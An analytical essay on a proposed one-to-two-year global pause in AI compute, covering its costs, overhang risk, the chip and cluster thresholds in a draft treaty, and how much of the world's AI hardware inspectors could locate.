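A pause of one or two years doesn't have to work forever. If it began while dangerous models still needed large clusters, the weak form of the objection wouldn't apply. But if the pause is kept on standby for an emergency, that emergency may come after dangerous models have stopped needing large clusters. Supporters can take this as a reason to hurry, and sceptics as a reason to doubt the whole idea.

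### When small leaks add up

Buterin's reply to much of this is that he only wants a cut of 90 to 99 percent. Suppose searchers missed a thousand sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Those sites would hold a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of today's stock, and governments could still reach a 90 percent cut by switching off most of the rest.

The reply fails if a single owner holds all the compute that escapes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which attributes about 1.12 million of the world's AI chips to China. If that is close to China's total, China could stay outside the agreement and the other countries could still achieve a 90 percent cut. That would be a success by Buterin's measure, but one of the two leading AI powers would be training models as before. The reply also fails if many owners, each with a small amount of escaped compute, learn to pool it well enough to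 train a dangerous model.

A pause would weaken further as AI work came to need less compute. If efficiency tripled each year, the tenth of the chip stock left outside the pause could do about as much after two years as nine-tenths could at the start, unless the shortage of chips slowed the research behind those gains.

The reply does not hold at the top of Buterin's range, a 99 percent cut. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, governments could not achieve that cut even by switching off every chip they had found.

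## The case that the cut would cost more than it gained

Some people would oppose a compute pause even if governments could find every data center and switch it off. They expect it to delay the benefits of AI, lead to a sudden jump in progress when the machines restart, and give rivals time to catch up. They also doubt that anyone would use the one or two years well enough to make up for this.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued much of this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose doubts that a global pause will happen, but would oppose even a successful one because the global institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Other writers who stress the drawbacks of a pause still favor some kinds.

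### What delay costs

Buterin accepts part of the argument. He thinks technology and economic growth have done people so much good that any delay "imposes costs that are hard to overstate".

A pause could delay medical cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If a two-year pause delayed those cures by two years, up to 124 million people would die in the meantime. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 more if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, building superintelligence at once would give people longer lives on average than never building it, unless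 the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent.

But development would resume after a pause, so the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk of catastrophe falls in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting for superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile in this model as long as the risk falls by at least about 2 percentage points a year.

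Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this death rate is too high and uses 0.75 percent instead, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. At that rate, a fall of half a point a year is enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, expects at least the first few years of delay to achieve this easily. He would also give a lot of weight to future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only people alive today as the correct approach.

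These arguments are all about benefits that don't exist yet. Most critics have in mind a ban on developing new models. Buterin's cut would do more harm in the short run, because it would also switch off most of the machines that run existing models. Bostrom lists a recession among the ways a pause could backfire, one that leaves people less hopeful and more willing to fight over existing resources.

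### The overhang argument

An overhang, in this debate, is the progress that developers could make very quickly if someone lifted a restriction. The argument that a pause creates a dangerous one goes like this:

1. Governments halt frontier AI for a time.
2. Meanwhile factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute.
3. The pause ends, and developers can use all of these improvements at once.
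4. AI advances within months as far as it would otherwise have advanced in years.
5. Safety researchers and governments get less time with each new level of ability than they would have had without a pause.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind. The argument is about how fast AI advances rather than how far, because developers would have had at least as many chips and ideas by the same date without the pause.

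The size of the jump depends heavily on the second step. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would double each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The table multiplies the two gains over a two-year pause. If research runs at half speed, it makes one year's progress during those two years.

| Chip factories | Research on algorithms | Effective compute at restart, compared with the day the pause began |
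|---|---|---|
| Keep running | Full speed | 36 times |
| Keep running | Half speed | 12 times |
| Stop | Half speed | 3 times |
| Stop | Stops | No change |

These are illustrations, but they make clear that the overhang could be large or almost nothing, depending on what else governments stop.

Belrose expects chips to keep improving, because so many industries use them that a ban on hardware research would be politically difficult. At Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is a 16-fold improvement over ten years but only about 1.7-fold over two. Most of the hardware overhang from a short pause would therefore come from more chips rather than better ones.

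A reader commenting on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2023 essay, reached a much higher figure. The reader calculated that training runs would be 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause, because hardware and algorithms would each improve 64-fold and spending would rise eightfold. With Belrose's rate for hardware and a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, the same calculation gives an increase of about 500 times. That is still a big jump, though most of it comes from algorithms and spending.

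The essay argues that these inputs would not keep growing as before. If AI companies can't train larger models, they buy fewer chips, chipmakers invest less in new factories, and fewer people enter the field. Commenters objected that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. The second objection doesn't apply to Buterin's pause, which would switch off most of the machines that run those models. However, a pause with a known end date might encourage companies to stockpile chips for the restart. Governments that wanted to prevent an overhang would probably have to halt production of AI chips or impound the new ones.

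### Ideas without experiments

Algorithmic progress is harder to stop than factories. Carlsmith cites a similar estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

He expects progress to be slower during a pause, because researchers test ideas with experiments, which take a lot of compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives another reason, that developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Some improvements also become useful only at large scale. But researchers could still run plenty of small experiments on the 1 to 10 percent of compute that remained,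 and Carlsmith notes that AI systems could speed up the research by doing it themselves.

### Sudden and gradual restarts

An overhang is dangerous only if developers can use it quickly. *Cruxes for overhang* therefore suggests raising a limit on training gradually. After a compute pause, for example, governments could bring back a tenth of the chips every few months. Belrose replies that even then, developers would gain hardware faster than they would have without a pause, and that politicians are unlikely to follow a careful schedule.

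Even without a schedule, practical limits might slow developers down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before going further. This would restrain companies that had to build new data centers after a pause, but would do little to restrain those whose data centers were intact but without power.

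There is little historical support for large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs, looking for cases where outside events interrupted progress and it then caught up rapidly. The land speed record came closest. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very fast for two years once drivers put jet engines in cars. War had interrupted record attempts while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. The review found no other good example, and it suggests that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. None of these cases involved a huge stock of working machines that their owners could switch back on, so they are weak evidence about a compute pause.

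One explanation AI Impacts offers is that governments rarely lift a restriction completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it when it ended a year later. This tendency makes a sudden restart less likely, but it also makes a pause more likely to outlast its two years, which is another of Bostrom's worries. Critics can reasonably fear either outcome, but the same pause can't lead to both a sudden restart and a permanent ban. The philosopher Toby Ord would accept some risk of a pause lasting too long. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because society would then have to decide to resume development, whereas a pause implies that it restarts automatically.

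### Who would catch up

Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a dialogue in which a supporter proposes a verified pause agreement with China and the opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one. Readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, complained that the opponent was a straw man, and some offered better arguments. One thought that China might agree to a pause because it is behind in chips and chip factories, and would use the time to catch up. If China then cheated, the American lead might by then have shrunk from ten years to two, or to nothing.

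Others replied that the United States could keep developing its own factories during the pause, and that if China is catching up anyway, it has more reason to agree now than it will in two years.

If both countries switch off the same share of their chips, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage in compute. The trailing country can still gain in anything the pause doesn't cover, such as algorithms, power plants and chip factories. Halting chip production and factory construction would reduce both this problem and the overhang, but at a higher economic cost. Carlsmith thinks a pause could in principle preserve everyone's relative position, but that in practice democratic countries might lose some or all of their lead. In his view, people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this, given that AI might help an authoritarian state gain permanent dominance.

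A large lead has its own dangers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI as a severe enough threat.

How much a lead is worth also depends on how dangerous AI is. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk from 60 percent to 50 if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10 percent to 50 if the rival has stopped. Two governments that believed these numbers and could check on each other would each have good reason to keep to a pause. A government that put the risk at 1 percent might think the same pause mainly helped its rival.

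### What a year or two could buy

Buterin sets all these costs against his claim that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He offers no evidence for the ratio. Supporting it would require comparing work on similar research problems in emergencies and in ordinary times, including emergency efforts that failed.

Carlsmith cites the Second World War, an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence. The Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. That is good evidence that countries can make an enormous effort when they are frightened enough, but not that research then goes a hundred times faster. Buterin's own essay gives the less encouraging example of the Covid pandemic, when, he writes, the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that the virus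 was airborne, and coercive rules caused a lasting political backlash.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a well-timed year could be worth several ordinary ones. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a dangerous system to study. In his model, which uses assumed rather than measured rates of progress, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before running short of easy problems. He therefore often favors a pause of months or a few years at that point, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pause is close to Buterin's emergency button in both timing and length.

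They also depend on researchers having enough compute to run the system and use it to help with their work. If a pause switched off every machine that could run the model, much of the gain would disappear. Belrose describes a similar problem before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and thinks their theoretical work achieved very little. Researchers in an emergency pause would be much better off if governments let them run and study the model that caused the alarm. Even after a 99 percent cut, reserving a tenth of the remaining compute for safety research would provide a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents.

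Some of the defenses that Buterin wants, such as better air filtering, need hardly any AI hardware, but they do need factories, money and public support. One or two years is a short time to build such defenses. Carlsmith considers using a pause for a more ambitious plan, increasing human intelligence by biological means so that smarter people could make AI safe, but he expects this to take more than a decade. He also points out that human safety researchers are few and slow. Making a superintelligence safe within two years would probably require a lot of help from AI, and therefore an exemption from the pause for the machines that provide it.

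### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about values, or about how dangerous AI is. Much of the rest turns on questions of fact:

- Where does industrial hardware end and consumer hardware begin, and how much of the same work can gaming cards do?
- How much of the world's AI compute can searchers locate, and does it come closer to 90 percent or 99?
- Can inspectors trace chips from the factory to their current owner, so that the hidden stock stops growing?
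- How much hidden compute would a developer need to keep training frontier models?
- Could the owners of many small sites pool their machines well enough to do the same?
- How fast could governments switch off registered data centers, what would that cost the economy, and could they keep them off?
- Which machines would have to stay on, for hospitals or safety research for example, and could inspectors stop their owners from training new models on them?
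- How far would the cut slow frontier AI, after better algorithms had made up for some of the missing compute?

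## Where industrial hardware ends and consumer hardware begins

Buterin wants to switch off industrial hardware and leave consumer hardware alone, but he doesn't say how to tell them apart. Chip design isn't enough to separate them, because gaming cards and AI accelerators both contain units for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training or running a model. Scher and colleagues, who had to write a definition for their draft treaty, found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They count any hardware that somebody could set up for AI, and base the registration requirement on quantity.

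### What a rule could measure

Chip type is the easiest thing to check at the factory. Today's accelerators carry large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that gaming cards lack. A rule covering only those accelerators would exempt gamers, but it would also exempt a warehouse full of gaming cards.

A limit on combined speed would cover the warehouse, because it counts operations per second on any chip. Scher and colleagues think speed matters more for training than any other property of a chip. But combined speed doesn't measure how well the chips work together. The chips in an H100 server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, while a gaming card uses the ordinary connection to its motherboard, which is about a seventh as fast. Gaming cards can therefore run modest models and train small ones quite well, but they are much worse than their speed suggests at training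 a large model together.

A limit on memory would restrict the size of the model each machine can run, because a model's parameters have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Larger models would have to be split across several machines. The limit would cover slow computers with a lot of memory, including some that hobbyists buy to run open-weight models at home.

Network bandwidth distinguishes a training cluster from a collection of unconnected chips better than anything else on the list, but the buyer decides how to connect the chips after the sale. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) therefore calls a bandwidth limit unenforceable at the time of sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues would reserve bandwidth for secondary checks because it is too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

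Electricity is at least easy to meter. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but draws about 1.28 kilowatts once its share of the server's processors, fans and power conversion is included. Sixteen therefore draw about 20 kilowatts and a thousand about 1.3 megawatts, but many ordinary businesses use as much. A fixed power limit would also allow more computing as chips became more efficient.

### The American export rule

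The remaining option is to classify chips by the market they are made for, as US export controls partly do. Rules from October 2023 give each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,824. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations and gets almost the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision.

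The 2023 rules control any chip that scores 4,800 or more, whatever its market. Below that score, the rules control only chips that are designed or marketed for data centers, score at least 1,600, and have high enough performance per unit of area. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

Manufacturers had done the same with bandwidth. The first version of the rule, in 2022, applied only to chips with both fast processing and fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but nearly all of the H100's processing speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The 2023 revision dropped the bandwidth test.

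The Commerce Department has kept changing which chips companies may sell. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000, and in November it tightened China's access again. The 2023 figures are therefore better evidence of how a rule can sort chips than of what an exporter may ship today. A pause would also need a limit on how many permitted chips one owner can put together, which the chip definitions don't provide.

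### The covered chip cluster

The draft treaty supplies that limit. It requires owners to register any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips that exceeds either of these amounts:

- a combined speed of 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second (a TPP of 253,184)
- a combined accelerator memory of 1,280 gigabytes, which is what 16 H100s contain

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the owner has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would qualify, as would every supercomputer.

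The 25-gigabit figure is lower than the speed of links between AI servers but higher than that of almost any internet connection outside a data center. A gaming PC therefore doesn't count as part of a cluster just because it's online, but it does if its owner joins it to others for a training run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added the memory limit in April 2026 because, without it, an evader could train a large model across many small clusters, each below the speed limit. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

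The wording still needs work, because MIRI's announcement describes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, while the definition uses the term "accelerator memory". If only high-bandwidth memory counts, the memory in gaming cards would be excluded. An evader could also alter the hardware after buying it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* mentions desoldering memory from other devices and fitting it to a new board.

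### How the proposed limits compare

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from the main proposals. The table converts the hardware limits into H100-equivalents. Its last column shows how long the largest unregistered cluster would take to reach the banned amount of training at half its top 8-bit speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

| Scheme | Hardware regulated above | Hardware limit | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Training banned above (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban |
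|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | None | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) | 10,000 (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 320 years |
| Aguirre | 1,000 (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 100,000 (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 32 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not set | Not set | Not set | 10²⁵ | n/a |

These schemes regulate hardware in different ways. Scher and colleagues would monitor hardware above their line, and Miotti and colleagues would license it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives an example in which fast-linked clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The example's 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit applies to running a model, so it restricts how much hardware one AI can use at a time.

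Scher and colleagues also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. The treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it could stop anyone from improving them much.

The United States is the only country whose government has set a compute threshold for clusters, and that threshold was more than 6,000 times the treaty's registration threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

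### Thirty-eight gaming cards or eleven desktops

The RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700 and 32 gigabytes of memory. It counts as 0.42 H100-equivalents by speed. An owner would need 38 of them to pass the treaty's speed limit, or 41 to pass the memory limit. TPP somewhat overstates the card's training speed. Training normally multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits, and the card runs at half speed in that mode, so an owner would need 76 cards to outpace 16 H100s.

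At the launch price, 38 cards cost about $76,000, and they draw about 22 kilowatts, so few people will have that many at home. Animation studios, university labs and former cryptocurrency miners might have them. The treaty counts all chips in one place, so a large gaming café or a shop with 38 boxed cards in stock could also qualify. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit spares individuals because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards with the same total rated speed cost about 15 percent of that.

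AI desktops are a bigger problem because they have a lot of memory for their computing speed. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer for people who develop or run models at their desks, has a TPP of about 2,000 and 128 gigabytes of memory. An owner would need 127 of them to pass the speed limit but only 11 to pass the memory limit. Eleven cost about $44,000 at the launch price and have less computing speed than two H100s. Apple has sold a version of its Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, and three of those would pass the memory limit.

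The main processor and graphics processor in these desktops share the same memory. The treaty's memory limit covers accelerator memory but not ordinary system memory, and the treaty leaves open whether shared memory counts. Counting it would bring some small offices and keen hobbyists under regulation, but excluding it could let an evader use such machines to get around the clause. One compromise would be to apply the memory limit only above a minimum speed, perhaps two H100-equivalents.

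Even a cluster that stays within both limits could run a very capable model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at around a terabyte, which fits into 1,280 gigabytes. The treaty allows this because its drafters don't consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. But Buterin's pause may begin after somebody has built a catastrophically dangerous model. If that model's parameters leak, an exemption for consumer hardware will also cover many machines that can run it.

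### Is 16 too low?

One reader of the treaty objected that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training run of the time, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and thought a limit of 64 would be cautious enough. The reply was that the treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less, and that the chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. With both corrections, 16 H100s would reach that threshold in about two years, and 64 would reach it in six months.

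The registration threshold of 16 follows from the training threshold of 10²⁴, so anyone who thinks 16 is too low mostly disagrees with the training threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a limit at 10²⁴ as the most cautious of three options, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. A training run of that size costs only about a million dollars.

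MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the figure by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff, where the right thing to do is brake. MIRI also admits that even 10²⁴ is a gamble and that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

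The reply to the reader is sound for a permanent halt, but a pause of one or two years could use a higher threshold. With unchanged methods, a developer with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 16 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents equals about 240 top-end gaming cards, which together cost nearly half a million dollars, so it would be far above what hobbyists own. It would also leave inspectors with fewer small sites to look for, which they struggle to find. However, a higher threshold works only while methods stay roughly the same, and they are changing quickly.

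### Why the line has to keep moving

As hardware improves, consumers slowly get closer to any fixed limit. The number of Nvidia's best gaming cards needed to exceed the treaty's speed limit fell from 112 of the 2020 model to 48 of the 2022 model and 38 of the 2025 model, a threefold drop in a little over four years.

Better training methods can have the same effect in a single year. Scher and colleagues assumed that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. That is close to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but more recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts about twentyfold over the next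 year, with a range from 2 to 200.

The next table shows how many H100-equivalents would be enough, after two years at each rate, to match what a cluster can do now.

| Cluster today | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

With a tenfold improvement each year, a single gaming card could do more in two years than 16 H100s can do today. Barnett thinks controlling hardware would probably become infeasible once one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a model needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today, one card would be enough in about nine years at the threefold rate and a little over four at the tenfold rate.

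These rates are uncertain and may not apply equally to small clusters. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern model design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern continues at larger scales, developers with little hardware gain less from new designs than these rates imply. But Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, some of it produced by larger models, and small developers can use that data too.

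Improvements in training methods have already loosened the fixed compute limits in published proposals. *Taking control* proposed a moratorium on training above 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2023, and Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size in 2025 could match a 2023 run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

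Regulators could lower the limits over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues want them to be able to do so quickly, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without a full vote in parliament. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

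Barnett argues that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. Without such restrictions, Buterin's line would have to allow for whatever researchers discover before and during the pause. A standby register could allow for those discoveries by recording much smaller clusters than the first shutdown order would cover. For example, if governments planned to switch off everything above 1,000 H100-equivalents, they could register everything above 100. That margin would last about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and one year if it improved tenfold.

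## How much of the world's AI compute can be located

A registration threshold only works if inspectors can find the clusters above it. "Finding" a chip can mean three things that people often confuse: knowing which company owns it, knowing which building it is in, or having sent someone inside to check that it's there. Public sources identify the owners of nearly 80 percent of the world's AI chips, but they identify the buildings that house only a little under half of the world's AI compute. The share that outsiders have checked on site is probably very small, though nobody appears to publish a figure.

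### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. A government trying to locate most of the world's AI hardware could therefore start by asking these five American companies where theirs is.

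Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so researchers infer most of the numbers from revenue and spending. Nvidia tells investors that its few largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Analysts estimate each customer's share of that half, and Epoch AI compares the estimates with what some of those customers spend on buildings and equipment, as its *Methodology* for the ownership data explains.

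In Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies and 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Switching off every chip traced to a named company would achieve a 78 percent cut, and a 90 percent cut would require about 2.5 million more chips. If China switched off all of its chips, governments could reach 90 percent by finding 40 percent of those 3.36 million. Without China, they would need to find about three-quarters.

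The owner of a chip often isn't its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. That suits a pause, because the cloud company can turn the machines off. A bigger limitation is that vendors count a chip as sold when they deliver it to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The finished server may not start running in a data center until months later.

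### From owners to buildings

Epoch AI also keeps a public database of large AI data centers. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of those delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records. On November 30 Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment without its cooling. (The match with the 15.7 million chips above is a coincidence.)

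The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, according to the latest figure, from December 3. It has added about a dozen sites since September, but its share rose by only two percentage points because the world's stock is growing so fast.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data center database gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent for the 46 percent figure. The range is wide because researchers estimate both the capacity of each site and the world total. The total comes from chip sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of those estimates have a range of about a factor of two. The total also omits smaller chipmakers and still counts retired chips.

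Researchers usually find a site by reading company announcements, news reports and permits, and then looking for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

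The combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site can use, because the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. They estimate how many chips a site holds from its power and from what is known about the chips its owner was buying at the time.

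Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Larger errors do happen. The researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

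The 46 percent covers only hardware already in place. The database also tracks sites under construction, which will be much larger. The five most powerful sites operating in November had a combined 4.4 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest planned sites, two of which are already among the five most powerful, should have a combined 9.1 gigawatts on completion in 2027 and 2028. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have no chips running at the start of December 2026 but 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. This helps a standby register because inspectors can see a site of that size for a year or more before it can compute anything.

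The figures for working sites go out of date quickly, however. On November 27, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Three days later, its figure was 1.48 million. The increase was about equal to the capacity of the world's largest AI data center in October 2025. A register that owners updated once a year would miss a lot of this growth.

### What is inside the buildings

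Satellite images are a good check on what owners announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel looked nearly complete only in August. Photographs taken from an airplane also showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis in spring 2025, when the company had permission for 15.

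But images from above don't show the chips. If a building's cooling fans are turning, computers are probably running inside, though they could be ordinary servers or include fewer accelerators than the owner declared.

The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Southeast Asia, shows how little an owner's name and address may reveal. According to Tom's Hardware, the company obtained as much as $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors, and American officials noticed that its imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centers. Tom's Hardware also reports that Singapore's government confirmed it was investigating possible export violations. In October 2025 Senator Cotton's office released a letter citing a report that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The buyer and the building were known, but officials had to visit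 to learn that the chips weren't in use.

### From five sites to 90 percent

Finding the five sites with the most compute is a good start, but they hold less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Together they have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The total in Epoch AI's ownership data is 20 million, but those data end in 2025 and the stock has grown a lot since then.

The world now has roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, if the 99 sites hold 46 percent of the total. The five largest sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If the other 94 average 800, because many contain older chips, the 99 sites together hold about 14 million. Given the confidence interval, the world total could be as high as 46 million.

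If the total stock is 30 million H100-equivalents, shutting down the five largest sites would cut compute by 16 percent, and shutting down all 99 would cut it by 46 percent. Beyond those 99, a 90 percent cut would require shutting down sites holding 13 million H100-equivalents, and a 99 percent cut would require shutting down sites holding 16 million. The table shows how many more sites that means, depending on their average size.

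| Average size of the additional sites (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | More sites needed for a 90 percent cut | More sites needed for a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 130 | 160 |
| 30,000 | 30 MW | 440 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 13,000 | 16,000 |

A 90 percent cut seems most likely to require locating a few hundred more sites. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and in the United States it concentrates on those that will reach about 100 megawatts, so some of the missing compute must be in large sites it hasn't tried to cover. New data centers in general are also fairly big. According to Arnold (2026), of the research firm BloombergNEF, companies were building more than 23 gigawatts of capacity at 831 sites in September 2025, an average of about 28 megawatts each. About three-quarters of that capacity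 was in the United States.

Making a list of this length isn't unrealistic. Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of how far governments control the AI hardware on their own soil.

Inspectors would have to rule out many more buildings if the threshold were lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount, partly because they lacked data on China. They estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power to run about 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts within a year, but covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would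 require an organization many times larger than the IAEA.

### China

China is the biggest gap in the public record. In September, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch's data, attributes the low count to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

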